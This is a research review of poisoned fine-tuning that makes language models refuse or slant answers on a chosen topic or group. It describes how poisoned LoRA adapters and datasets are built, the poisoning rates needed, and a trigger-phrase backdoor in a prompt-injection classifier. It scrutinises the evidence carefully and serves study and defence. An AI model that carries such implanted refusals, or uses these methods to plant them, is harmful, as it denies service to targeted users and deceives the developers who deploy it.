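# Targeted censorship and bias from poisoned fine-tuning of language models

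## Refusal training, fine-tuning and data poisoning

In targeted censorship through poisoned fine-tuning, an attacker adds a small number of doctored examples to the data that developers use to adapt a language model. The model then refuses harmless questions about one topic or from one group of people, or slants its answers about that topic or group, but otherwise works as before. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) demonstrates this with a health assistant built from ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot. The assistant asks each patient for name, age, gender and ethnicity before taking questions. It refused nearly a quarter of the questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian and hardly any of the same questions from others.

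Whoever runs a poisoned assistant may not notice the attack, because developers deliberately train these models to refuse some requests, and a refusal caused by poisoning looks like ordinary caution. Here, a refusal is any reply that declines to answer, with or without a reason. The target is the topic or group of people that the attacker wants the model to refuse or misrepresent.

### How a model learns to refuse

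A language model starts out as a predictor of text. During pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning deals with that. Developers collect pairs, each an instruction *x* with a response *y* that they would like to see, and train the model to lower the loss

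L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each step, the model uses the instruction and the response so far to assign a probability to the next token in the example. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The formula is the same whether the response is helpful or an apology. If the example response to an instruction is "I can't help with that", training makes the model more likely to give that apology to the same instruction and to similar ones.

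Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many safety examples it takes to make a fine-tuned model less harmful. They started with 20,000 ordinary instruction-response pairs from Alpaca, a public dataset written largely by another language model, and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe reply, in most cases a refusal. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 added examples and dropped sharply with 500 to 1,000, roughly 2.5% to 5% of the mix. The paper's headline figure is 3%. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 77.16% without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

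Bianchi and colleagues also found that the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that share words with harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. The test was small and the models are three years old. Still, it matters here that a model can refuse many harmless questions while its benchmark scores stay the same, presumably because the benchmarks contain no such questions. The refusals in this experiment were accidental and spread across topics, whereas an attacker would want to cause them deliberately on a chosen topic.

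Safety data has another regularity that an attacker can use. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) points out that in standard safety examples, the refusal nearly always comes in the first few tokens of the reply. A model trained on these examples learns to either refuse or comply at the very start, based only on the prompt. The paper treats this as a weakness because such a model has trouble stopping once it has begun a harmful answer. It also means that the behaviour an attacker needs to implant is short and always comes at the start of the reply.

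Some legitimate refusals have nothing to do with harm. Al Mamun and colleagues note that developers may train a model to avoid certain kinds of financial advice or to turn away questions outside its assigned subject. So a refusal to answer a harmless question is not by itself a sign of tampering.

### Adapters and why people download them

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computing time. Many people who customise open models therefore train an adapter, which Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a documentation page from the company behind a very large sharing site for open models, describes as a small number of extra parameters on top of a pretrained model. The base model stays frozen and only the extra parameters change. The commonest kind, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one of the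 model's weight matrices, W, with *d* rows and *d* columns. LoRA leaves W alone and learns two thin matrices, B (*d* by *r*) and A (*r* by *d*), whose product, up to a scaling factor, it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The resulting file is small, and anyone can upload it, download it and attach it to the right base model.

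People download strangers' adapters because someone else has already gathered the data, for example on medical advice or contract review, and paid for the training. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. It also reported that unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. An undated table on the site, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists 94,320 adapters for Qwen models alone and about 226,000 for models from the twenty makers with the most derivatives, though some of the 226,000 are for image models.

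Users mostly get their base models from established publishers but their adapters from whoever posted them, as *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) observes. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) asserts, without measuring it, that users often deploy an adapter after no more than a quick sanity check. Closer inspection might not help, because LoRA weights are hard to examine directly for hidden behaviour, as the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses.

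However, a poisoned adapter from an unknown account would most likely reach almost nobody. According to Hugging Face, about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, and the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. To reach more people, an attacker needs to offer something they want or alter something they already use. Altering an existing adapter is possible at least in the laboratory. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* presents a method for adding hidden behaviour to an adapter without access to its original training data.

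### Data poisoning and its aims

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to make the trained model misbehave in a way the attacker has chosen. The poisoning rate is the share of fine-tuning examples that are poisoned. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker alters only the data and the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. An adapter publisher who poisons the data but otherwise trains normally falls between the two, and Al Mamun and colleagues call that case data poisoning.

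Attackers poison models for different purposes. Some add examples in which the model complies with harmful requests, which undoes its safety training. Researchers usually call this a jailbreak attack. Others want a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as an unusual word or phrase, appears. These two aims overlap in practice because a trigger can also unlock harmful answers. Targeted censorship and bias do the opposite of a jailbreak, making the model refuse harmless requests it would otherwise have answered properly, or slant its answers to them. Al Mamun and colleagues named their method for implanting targeted refusals Subversive Alignment Injection (SAI), where "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

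Lelle trained an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to sort prompts into benign ones and "injections", which are attempts to insert instructions that override a system's own. To the 546 genuine training examples Lelle added 25 poisoned ones, each an injection labeled "benign" with a fixed trigger phrase (a citation of an internet standard) in front. The finished adapter labeled all 60 test injections benign when they carried the phrase. On the ordinary test it scored 95.7%, the same as an adapter trained without poisoned examples. With only 10 poisoned examples, the attack had almost no effect. These figures come from single training runs, tested on 116 prompts, so the exact match in accuracy means little, but the attack's success rate still averaged above 90% in repeat runs with 23 and 24 poisoned examples.

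Somebody has to know Lelle's phrase and type it, whereas the topic itself sets off targeted refusal. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, meaning that the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged and expects the behaviour on a chosen class of prompts, such as all those that discuss political issues. This helps an attacker who publishes an adapter and cannot insert words into other people's prompts, because patients will mention their ethnicity and voters will mention a party on their own. It also makes the attack easier to discover. A random test will almost never contain a secret phrase, but anybody who asks about the target can run into the refusals, though they may not recognise them as an attack.

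### Who could tamper

A contributor to a public dataset controls the text of some examples and little else. The developer who downloads the dataset chooses the base model, mixes in other data, perhaps filters it, and sets up the training, so the contributor cannot know the final poisoning rate. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers nevertheless assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack beforehand. Results from those papers probably overstate a contributor's chance of success.

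The publisher of an adapter has far more control. In Lelle's account, the publisher chooses all the training data and the whole training procedure, can test the adapter as often as necessary before release, and writes the description that users will read. The publisher cannot alter the base model, whose files users can verify, or the software in which they run it. Al Mamun and colleagues assume a similar attacker with modest hardware, about 1,500 poisoned examples and some 8,500 ordinary ones from public sources. They also assume the attacker has no access to the model's architecture, which is hard to take literally because an adapter has to match the dimensions of its base model.

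A low poisoning rate also matters less to a publisher than to a dataset contributor. Al Mamun and colleagues count a low rate as a merit of an attack because less poisoned data costs less to produce and is harder to detect. That is right for a contributor, but a publisher doesn't have to show anyone the training data, and so can raise the rate as long as the adapter still behaves acceptably on other topics.

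Developers also buy or generate synthetic data, and the supplier of that data decides which prompts are refused and how the refusals are worded. To make their safety dataset, Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions that human testers had written to provoke bad behaviour. One supplier's model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote the safe replies, which the researchers then reviewed by hand. The developer still controls the training mix and can read the data it receives, as these researchers did. Reviewing every reply is feasible for 2,000 replies but much harder for a dataset a hundred times the size.

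The remaining candidate is a participant in shared training. In federated learning, several parties train one model without pooling their data. Each trains an adapter on its own private examples and sends only the changed weights to a central server, which combines them and returns the result for another round. A malicious participant controls its own data, training settings and loss function, and can drop out at any time. It cannot control the honest participants or how the server combines the updates. The server can inspect the updates but not the examples used to produce them.

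The threat model of Al Mamun and colleagues covers the publisher and the participant. Extending it to the contributor and the supplier is a reasonable extrapolation, since the training mechanics are the same, but their weaker control should make the attack harder. Pretraining data can also be poisoned. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that planted web comments could end up in about 0.13% of crawled documents, although in their larger models most of the effect disappeared after fine-tuning.

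### What a successful attack requires

An attack succeeds only if three conditions hold at once. The model must refuse or misrepresent the target often enough to matter. It must still answer normally about other topics and groups. Its safety and its general utility, or how well it does on ordinary tasks unrelated to the target, must also stay close to the clean baseline. This baseline is the same model after the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also shifts a model's scores and tends to weaken its earlier safety training, so a comparison with the untouched base model would mix those changes up with the effects of the poison.

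Work on triggers usually sets only two conditions. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, for example, requires that the model learn the malicious behaviour and keep its original function on harmless inputs. That is enough when the trigger is a secret phrase, because ordinary prompts do not contain it. But an attack that targets a topic can also cause spillover, where the poisoned behaviour appears on prompts that are not about the target. A model that an attacker has taught to refuse questions about one political party may start refusing questions about the rival party, or about elections generally. A benchmark of arithmetic and reading comprehension would miss this, so normal behaviour on other topics needs a test separate from the one for general utility.

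Meeting one of these conditions can also make another harder to meet. In experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, adding refusal examples first made the model safer, but adding more made it refuse harmless questions about weeds and photographs. An attacker who keeps adding refusals about the target until the model reliably produces them runs the same risk, and so must also train the model not to refuse requests outside the target.

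## How poisoned examples teach a model to refuse one topic or group

Two years before Al Mamun and colleagues presented SAI, Shu and colleagues used poisoned examples to make language models refuse harmless questions, though without singling out a topic. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), they started with 52,000 instructions that GPT-4 had answered. They drew a random pool of 5,200 and replaced some or all of its answers with refusals, for a poisoning rate between 1% and 10%. To produce the refusals, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to explain why it could not answer each question. They left that request out of the training data and paired each explanation with the original question.

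Shu and colleagues trained three sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, for three passes over this data. They tested the models on about 15,000 human-written instructions from a separate dataset. The poisoned models made up new excuses for questions that were not in the training data. When asked which American state is the largest, one replied that it had no access to real-time information. Shu and colleagues counted only "informative" refusals, those that give a reason, because a plausible reason is less likely to make a user suspicious. In a comparison run, they gave every poisoned example the same apology. The models then produced fewer informative refusals as the poisoning rate rose, so they evidently learn the style of the refusals as well as the habit of refusing.

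Benchmark scores hardly changed, although one comparison could not have shown any damage because the model was already scoring near chance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, guessing would give 25%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 25.39% without poisoning and 25.36% at the highest poisoning rate.

Shu and colleagues picked the poisoned questions at random, so nothing in a question indicated whether the model should refuse it. A model trained this way becomes less helpful in general, and any user may run into the refusals. To censor one topic, the attacker has to tie the refusals to a feature of the prompt and ensure that the model still answers prompts without that feature. SAI added this step. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, also uses the phrase "targeted refusal", but there the attacker ties the refusal to an inserted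 trigger, regardless of the prompt's subject.

### Tying the refusal to the target

Al Mamun and colleagues define the basic attack by what it adds to the training data. Let T be the set of harmless instructions that the attacker wants the model to refuse, and let r(x) be a refusal of instruction x. The poisoned examples are then

P = {(x, r(x)) : x ∈ T}

and the model trains on these together with ordinary instructions and their answers. The loss function is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, so the effect depends entirely on which examples the attacker puts in.

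For the target "men", Al Mamun and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmless questions about men on many subjects, each followed by a refusal. GPT-4o then rewrote these questions with another gender in place of men and answered them properly. It also wrote and answered a smaller number of new questions about other genders. The data for the Democratic Party follows the same plan, with answered questions about Republicans, Libertarians, Greens and other American parties. The researchers mixed all this into instruction-following examples from Alpaca, which keep the model helpful on other subjects. They also added a few hundred safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues so the model would keep refusing harmful requests.

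The rewritten questions with real answers are included to teach the model that the mention of men is what should trigger a refusal. Without them, the mix would contain only the refusals and the Alpaca examples, and the refused questions would differ from the answered ones in many ways besides mentioning men. They would all come from GPT-4o and name a group of people, and many might concern health or clothing. The model could reach a low loss by using any of these cues, and it might then refuse questions about women's health as well.

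A matched pair rules those cues out. One question might ask which scholarships are open to men, with a refusal, and its partner might ask which scholarships are open to women, with a list. Say the model ignores the group and refuses both questions with the same probability s. Its loss on the choice between refusing and answering is then

−log s − log(1 − s)

which is smallest at s = ½, where it comes to 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The model cannot get below that value on the pair unless it gives the two questions different probabilities of refusal, and the questions differ only in the group. As training pushes the loss towards zero, it pushes the model to use the group as the deciding cue.

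*ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, also pairs altered and normal replies to the same instructions. In most of its attacks, an inserted trigger determines which reply the model learns to give, but in one, a famous person's name alone prompts hostile replies.

### Four models and four targets

In the main experiment, Al Mamun and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-7B, Llama-13B, Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B. The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. Each adapter's training set held 10,000 examples: 8,500 from Alpaca, 300 safety examples and 1,200 aimed at the target. The researchers then asked each model 100 harmless test questions per target, along with the same questions about a comparable group.

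In the table, the first number in each cell is the targeted refusal rate and the second is the refusal rate on questions outside the target, both in percent.

| Model | Democratic Party | Men | Gamers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 91 / 1.5 | 87 / 2 | 88 / 4 | 85 / 3 |
| Llama-13B | 93 / 1 | 88 / 3 | 90 / 4 | 88 / 1 |
| Llama2-7B | 93 / 2 | 88 / 3 | 90 / 2 | 91 / 1 |
| Falcon-7B | 90 / 2.5 | 86 / 2 | 89 / 3 | 88 / 2 |

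The attack worked in all sixteen cases, with targeted refusal between 85% and 93% and refusal elsewhere between 1% and 4%. Helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to those of the clean models. The differences within the table mean little because, with 100 questions, a rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. They are not good evidence that lawyers are harder to censor than Democrats or that Llama2-7B is the weakest model.

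The gap in refusals between the target and everything else is far too large to be due to chance. Al Mamun and colleagues also express it as a demographic parity gap (ΔDP), the difference in how often the model answers each of two groups, which averages about 88 percentage points for Llama2-7B. They do not report how often the clean models refused the target questions. That rate was probably low, since the poisoned models rarely refused the comparison questions, but it would have been worth checking for lawyers in particular, because some assistants refuse legal questions even without poisoning.

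The 1,200 examples are 12% of the training set, which Al Mamun and colleagues treat as the poisoning rate. But they also say that adding the answered questions about other groups raises the rate, so the 1,200 appear to include both refusals and real answers. If the two are roughly equal in number, as the procedure for generating them suggests, refusals made up only about 6% of the data for men and for the Democratic Party.

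The experiment also doesn't show how much the matched answers help prevent spillover, though the argument that they do is a good one. Al Mamun and colleagues state that these answers make the refusals more effective, but they report no run without them. Their description of the data includes matched answers for men and the Democratic Party but mentions none for gamers and lawyers. Yet refusal outside the target, averaged over the four models, was nearly the same, at about 2.1% for men and the Democratic Party and 2.5% for gamers and lawyers. Perhaps the researchers used matched answers for all four targets and described only two. If not, the refusals for gamers and lawyers rarely spread beyond the target even without matched answers, at least on the test questions.

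### How much poison it takes

A poisoning rate of 12% is high for an attack through a public dataset. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on Llama2-7B with fewer poisoned examples and averaged the refusal rate over the four targets. The middle column below assumes that the training set stayed at 10,000 examples.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | Targeted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
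| 0.1% | 10 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 14% |
| 1% | 100 | 40% |
| 2% | 200 | 68% |
| 5% | 500 | 76% |
| 8% | 800 | 84% |
| 12% | 1,200 | 90% |

Most of the increase in refusals occurs as the poisoned share of the data rises from 0.5% to 2%. Using six times as much poisoned data as at 2% raises the refusal rate by only another 22 percentage points. A contributor who slips 200 examples into a set of this size can therefore achieve most of the possible effect. Al Mamun and colleagues also cite a refusal rate of about 72% at 2% poisoning for Llama3.1-8B, a later Meta model, close to the 68% for Llama2-7B.

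Al Mamun and colleagues' headline claim, which appears in their list of contributions and again in the discussion, is that controlling 0.1% of the fine-tuning data is enough to induce bias and censorship. But their own curve shows a refusal rate of only 4% at that point, which is too low to call censorship. The same model refused about 2% of questions outside the target in the main experiment, and the difference could easily be chance, even over four targets with 100 questions each.

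In the introduction, the researchers qualify the claim by saying that the amount of poisoned data needed depends on the scope of the refusal. That is reasonable in principle, but they tested a narrower scope at 0.2%, not at 0.1%, and none of their reported refusal rates shows a strong effect at 0.1%. The claim that 2% is enough for a broad target has much better support.

In a narrow experiment, Al Mamun and colleagues trained models to refuse only those questions about the Democratic Party that concerned healthcare policy. With about 20 poisoned examples in 10,000 (0.2%), Llama2-7B refused 73% of such questions and Llama3.1-8B refused 76%. The same amount of poison would probably have produced a refusal rate between 4% and 14% on the broad targets.

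Al Mamun and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of contexts the poisoned examples must cover. People ask about a political party in connection with taxes, history, candidates, voting procedures and much else. A model that has seen refusals in some of these contexts tends to keep answering in the others, so a broad target needs examples spread across all of them. When the target is only one party's health policy, the same 20 examples all reinforce each other. Lelle needed a similar number, about two dozen, to make a secret phrase work.

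Part of the high refusal rate may come from the test, however. Questions on a narrow subject vary less, so 20 training questions about one party's healthcare policy will resemble the test questions on that policy more closely than 20 questions about men would resemble other questions about men. The researchers also do not report whether the model still answered questions about the Democrats' other policies. The ΔDP of about 71 points for Llama2-7B implies that it refused only about 2% of the comparison questions. If those questions were about other parties, as seems likely, the refusals were mostly limited to the Democrats, but not necessarily to their healthcare policy.

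Poisoning the same share of data has less effect in federated learning. Al Mamun and colleagues simulated ten participants with 500 examples each, one of whom trained entirely on material about the target and so supplied a tenth of all the data. The shared model refused 59% of questions about the target on average, and close to 10% of questions on other topics. When one party trains an adapter alone, a similar share of poisoned data gives a refusal rate of 84% to 90%. Averaging the ten updates presumably weakens the effect of the poisoned data. The malicious participant's lack of ordinary examples to limit the refusals may also matter.

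Al Mamun and colleagues also let this participant change its loss function to give extra weight to mistakes on questions about the target. Refusal on the target then rose to 66%, and refusal on other topics fell to about 6%.

### Refusing a subject and refusing a person

Al Mamun and colleagues describe all four targets as cases of bias, but the training questions differ between targets. Those for men and for the Democratic Party are about the target, so the result is censorship of a subject. Anyone who asks about men gets a refusal, including a woman asking about her father's heart medication, while a man who asks about his tax return gets an answer. This censorship puts men at a disadvantage mainly because they probably ask about men more often than other people do.

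For gamers and lawyers, the researchers wanted the model to refuse a type of *user*. GPT-4o wrote questions that a gamer or a lawyer would ask, followed by refusals. But a language model can only recognise such users from the text, either because they mention being a lawyer, for example, or because they ask the kind of question lawyers ask. The paper describes the lawyers' data as "lawyer specific instruction in law domain", which suggests subject matter and doesn't indicate that the questions had to mention the user's profession. The published instructions for generating the lawyers' questions ask for topics suited to gamers, probably because of a copying error, so they don't clarify what the data contained.

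A model that refuses based on subject matter would turn away a tenant asking about an eviction notice as well as a lawyer with a legal question. If the model instead refuses based on profession, it would answer the tenant but might refuse a lawyer who wants a soup recipe. The researchers report no test to distinguish the two, such as asking the model the same legal question once as a lawyer and once as a nurse, then doing the same with a question about soup.

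The low refusal rates outside the target do not show whether the model learned to refuse lawyers or to refuse any question about the law. For men, the researchers made the comparison questions by replacing the word for the target with the word for another group. That method cannot be applied to a question about contract law that never contains the word "lawyer". If the comparison questions for lawyers were legal questions from other people, a refusal rate of 1% to 3% would be good evidence that the model recognised the profession. If they were questions typical of other occupations, the result would fit a model that refuses anything about the law. The second possibility seems more likely, given how the researchers describe the training data, but this is a guess.

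The clearest case of refusing a person is the ChatDoctor assistant, because its test questions were identical except for the patient's stated ethnicity.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The four models in the main experiment date from 2023 and have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Llama3.1-8B, from 2024, appears in only a couple of the results. The existing results show no consistent trend with size or age, so it is hard to say how a much larger recent model would respond. Among the three OPT models that Shu and colleagues trained to refuse, the middle-sized one learned fastest. They also tried to make models mention a brand name, and found Llama2-7B harder to poison than the older Llama-7B at poisoning rates of 5% or less. But when Al Mamun and colleagues trained models to refuse, Llama2-7B was at least as easy to poison as the other three.

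A more serious limitation is the length of training. Al Mamun and colleagues ran 100 passes over the data, whereas Shu and colleagues ran three. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the model was therefore trained on 200 poisoned examples 20,000 times in total. An adapter's publisher can train for that long, so the results apply to that attacker. But a developer who trains on a contributor's data may stop after three passes, which would reduce the total to 600. The refusal rate at a given poisoning rate could then be much lower. Al Mamun and colleagues did not test shorter training, except in the federated setting, where halving the passes in each round lowered the refusal rate slightly.

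The test questions also came from the same source as the training questions. A model that writes hundreds of questions about men will repeat subjects and phrasings. Al Mamun and colleagues do not describe removing test questions that closely resemble training ones. After 100 passes, a poisoned model could do well on near-copies without learning to recognise the target in general. Real users also write differently. They misspell words and may ask about "my husband" without using the word "men".

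There is some evidence against this worry. In a later experiment with nine kinds of chat task, Al Mamun and colleagues used prompts from a public library alongside new ones from GPT-4, and the poisoned model refused the library prompts more often. They give no separate figures, and those prompts included a user profile that named the target group, so the model did not have to infer it. Shu and colleagues ran a more demanding test of their untargeted attack, training on machine-written data and testing on questions written by people, and the refusals carried over. Targeted refusals seem likely to carry over too, though probably at a lower rate than the 85% to 93% in the main experiment.

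*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* came out as a preprint in August 2025. As of October 2026, it appears to have no peer-reviewed version and no direct replication by another group. Other researchers have since implanted refusals by related methods. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes adapters trained to refuse harmless questions, and finds these refusals harder to suppress than other implanted behaviours.

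*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) is the closest thing to an independent test. Its attack also aims to make a model refuse harmless requests on chosen sensitive topics. The training set has 13,300 examples, of which 1,300 are harmless requests on sensitive topics and the rest are general instructions. The evaluation uses 300 independently generated requests about the target topics, which is a better check than using questions from the same generator. But the data and the way the attack reaches the developer differ from those in Al Mamun and colleagues' study, so the results could support the general idea of topic-based refusal but not confirm the rates that study reports.

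## Why an aligned model learns new refusals easily

Al Mamun and colleagues hypothesize that the attack works with so little data because making a model refuse a chosen set of prompts is generally easier than making it answer them in a new way. An aligned model can already refuse, so the attacker only has to change when it does so. They use the same idea to explain why the attack gets past filters that discard high-loss training examples, and why poisoned updates in federated learning stay close to the shared model.

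### A decision in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much a refusal depends on its opening words in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse them, and 96.1% of its replies began with one of two stock phrases. They then took the base version of the model, which has no safety training, and forced each reply to start with a refusal phrase. This reduced the share of requests that got harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had evidently learned in pretraining that text that begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it.

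Safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words of a response, and it seems to do so. Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models' next-token probabilities at each position in a harmful answer and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to how little the later tokens contribute to training, because the model already predicts them well once the opening of a refusal is in place.

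The same should hold for a poisoned example that pairs a harmless question about men with an apology. The model gives the start of the apology a low probability, but after the first few words it can complete the refusal without learning anything new. If the attacker instead wants the model to give a false account of a party's tax policy, the training example may contain low-probability words throughout.

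Some newer training methods spread the decision to refuse over more of the reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before deciding, and the largest changes appear around where it decides. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models that reason before they answer, and their difference from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts. An attacker might have to alter such a model's reasoning as well as its opening words, but Al Mamun and colleagues did not test any reasoning models.

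It is also unclear how much the earlier alignment helps the attacker. Two of the models in the main experiment, Llama-7B and Falcon-7B, appear to be base models, since Al Mamun and colleagues cite the papers on the pretrained versions. Poisoning worked about as well on them as on Llama2-7B. These two models may have learned to refuse from the safety examples in the same training mix or from the poisoned examples. The forced openings in Qi and colleagues' experiment suggest that much of the ability to refuse comes from pretraining. Poisoning a base model and its aligned version with the same data, without the safety examples, would show whether alignment makes a difference.

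### The cost of changing a probability

To make the hypothesis precise, Al Mamun and colleagues use Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take a prompt *x*, and let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives reply *y*, and π(y | x) the probability after fine-tuning. The divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y | x) ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

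where the sum runs over all possible replies. In other words, draw replies from the new model, work out how many times likelier each one has become, take the logarithm and average the results. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. It is large if the new model often gives replies that the old one almost never gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the original model refuses a prompt with probability *p* and the attacker wants to raise that to α. The change with the smallest divergence multiplies the probability of every refusal by α/p and that of every other reply by (1−α)/(1−p). The relative likelihoods of different refusals stay the same, and so do those of different answers. The average then has only two terms, and the minimum cost is

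D(α‖p) = α ln(α/p) + (1−α) ln[(1−α)/(1−p)]

Take α = 0.9, close to the refusal rates in the main experiment. If the model already refuses the prompt one time in a hundred (p = 0.01), the cost is

0.9 ln(90) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 4.05 − 0.23 ≈ 3.8 nats

If it refuses one time in a million (p = 0.000001), the cost is

0.9 ln(900,000) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.999999) ≈ 12.34 − 0.23 ≈ 12.1 nats

Both values of *p* are illustrative, not measured. The change needed to implant a behaviour depends on the logarithm of *p*, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds about 2.1 nats. A behaviour that is initially ten thousand times rarer needs a change roughly three times as large.

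Al Mamun and colleagues measure the change needed to teach a model a new kind of answer as D(α‖p) plus a "shaping" term, where *p* is now the starting probability of the new behaviour. The shaping term measures how much the relative likelihoods of replies change, both within the new behaviour and outside it. It can't be negative, and they conclude that refusal normally requires a smaller change.

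### What the proof leaves open

The shaping term is zero when the divergence is minimised. If the attacker requires only that the new behaviour occur with probability α, the smallest change again scales the existing probabilities up or down without changing their proportions. Al Mamun and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that minimising the divergence sets this term to zero "whenever possible". That is possible here as long as the original model gives the behaviour some probability, so refusals and new answers have the same formula.

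An attacker who insists on a particular distribution of answers does have to change the model more than one who accepts any refusal. A model that must always give one exact reply *y\** has a KL divergence of −ln π₀(y\* | x) from the original model. For a reply of 100 tokens, each of which the original model would have predicted with probability one half, this is about 69 nats. But requiring exact wording increases the divergence for refusals too, and the poisoned examples in SAI do contain particular refusals written by GPT-4o. A fair comparison should therefore be equally strict about the wording of refusals and answers.

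Another gap in the proposition is that a positive shaping term isn't enough to make refusal require a smaller change to the model than the new behaviour. Al Mamun and colleagues state that it is enough, and that refusal starting out at least as likely as the new behaviour is also enough. Suppose the original model refuses a prompt one time in a million but shows the new behaviour one time in ten, and shaping adds 1 nat to the change required for the new behaviour. Raising refusal to 90% requires a change of 12.1 nats, while raising the new behaviour to 90% requires about 2.8 nats, including shaping. The proof for this case shows only that adding a positive number to the change required for the new behaviour makes it larger, and doesn't account for the starting probability of refusal.

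So the argument depends on the model being more likely, before any poisoning, to refuse the target prompts than to show the new behaviour. Al Mamun and colleagues do not measure either probability. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so it may well push the probability of refusing an ordinary question about men close to zero. Refusal is probably more likely at the start for questions that sound risky, as with the overcautious models in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, and for subjects such as law or medicine, on which assistants often hedge.

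Counting refusals would not settle this, because a model that refuses none of 100 harmless questions could have a refusal probability anywhere from zero to about 3%, which includes both of the illustrative values above. The refusal probability has to be calculated from the model's token probabilities. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) make a quick estimate by identifying the tokens that usually begin a model's refusals and adding up the probabilities the model assigns to them at the start of its reply. For some models the only such token is "I", which also begins many ordinary answers, so the estimate could be much too high on harmless prompts. Calculating the probabilities of several complete refusal openings would be more accurate.

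The new behaviour can also be fairly likely before fine-tuning. Al Mamun and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of implanting biased content depends on how far it departs from what the model would have written anyway, so a slight slant might be easy to implant. Jailbreaking is easy too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and the share of test requests that it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. If those shares are treated as probabilities on a single prompt, the formula gives a minimum change of about 3.3 nats, close to the 3.8 nats for the more likely refusal. In that experiment, too, fine-tuning changed the first few tokens most. A change seems to be easy when the model can already produce the behaviour and only needs to start its response differently, as with refusal.

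Even with good measurements, the formula would give only a lower limit on how much the replies must change. It doesn't directly give the number of poisoned examples or the size of the change in the weights, because it treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. It also doesn't explain targeting, since a model that refused every question would meet the requirement on the target prompts too.

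### Training towards refusals and towards new answers

Al Mamun and colleagues tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning an aligned Llama2-7B model twice on the same 100 prompts, once with a refusal to every prompt and once with answers they did not expect the original model to give. They tracked the training loss and the size of the weight updates, and report that the refusals required smaller gradients, which determine how far training moves each weight. They present the comparison as curves and do not state the size of the gap.

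Using the same prompts in both runs removes one source of difference, but the two sets of replies probably differ in more than whether they refuse. Refusals tend to share an opening and much of their wording, so a model that learns one has nearly learned the other 99. If the unfamiliar answers varied from prompt to prompt, the model had much more to learn, and this would be true even if it had no existing tendency to refuse. The researchers also chose those answers because the model was unlikely to give them, so the experiment was set up to meet the condition that the mathematical argument needs.

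A third run could separate these explanations by pairing all 100 prompts with near-identical replies that are not refusals, such as a short paragraph about the weather. If the model learned those as easily as the refusals, repetition would explain the result. If refusals were still much easier, that would support the idea that the model was drawing on something it already had. Repeating the experiment on the base version of Llama2-7B would then show how much of the advantage comes from alignment.

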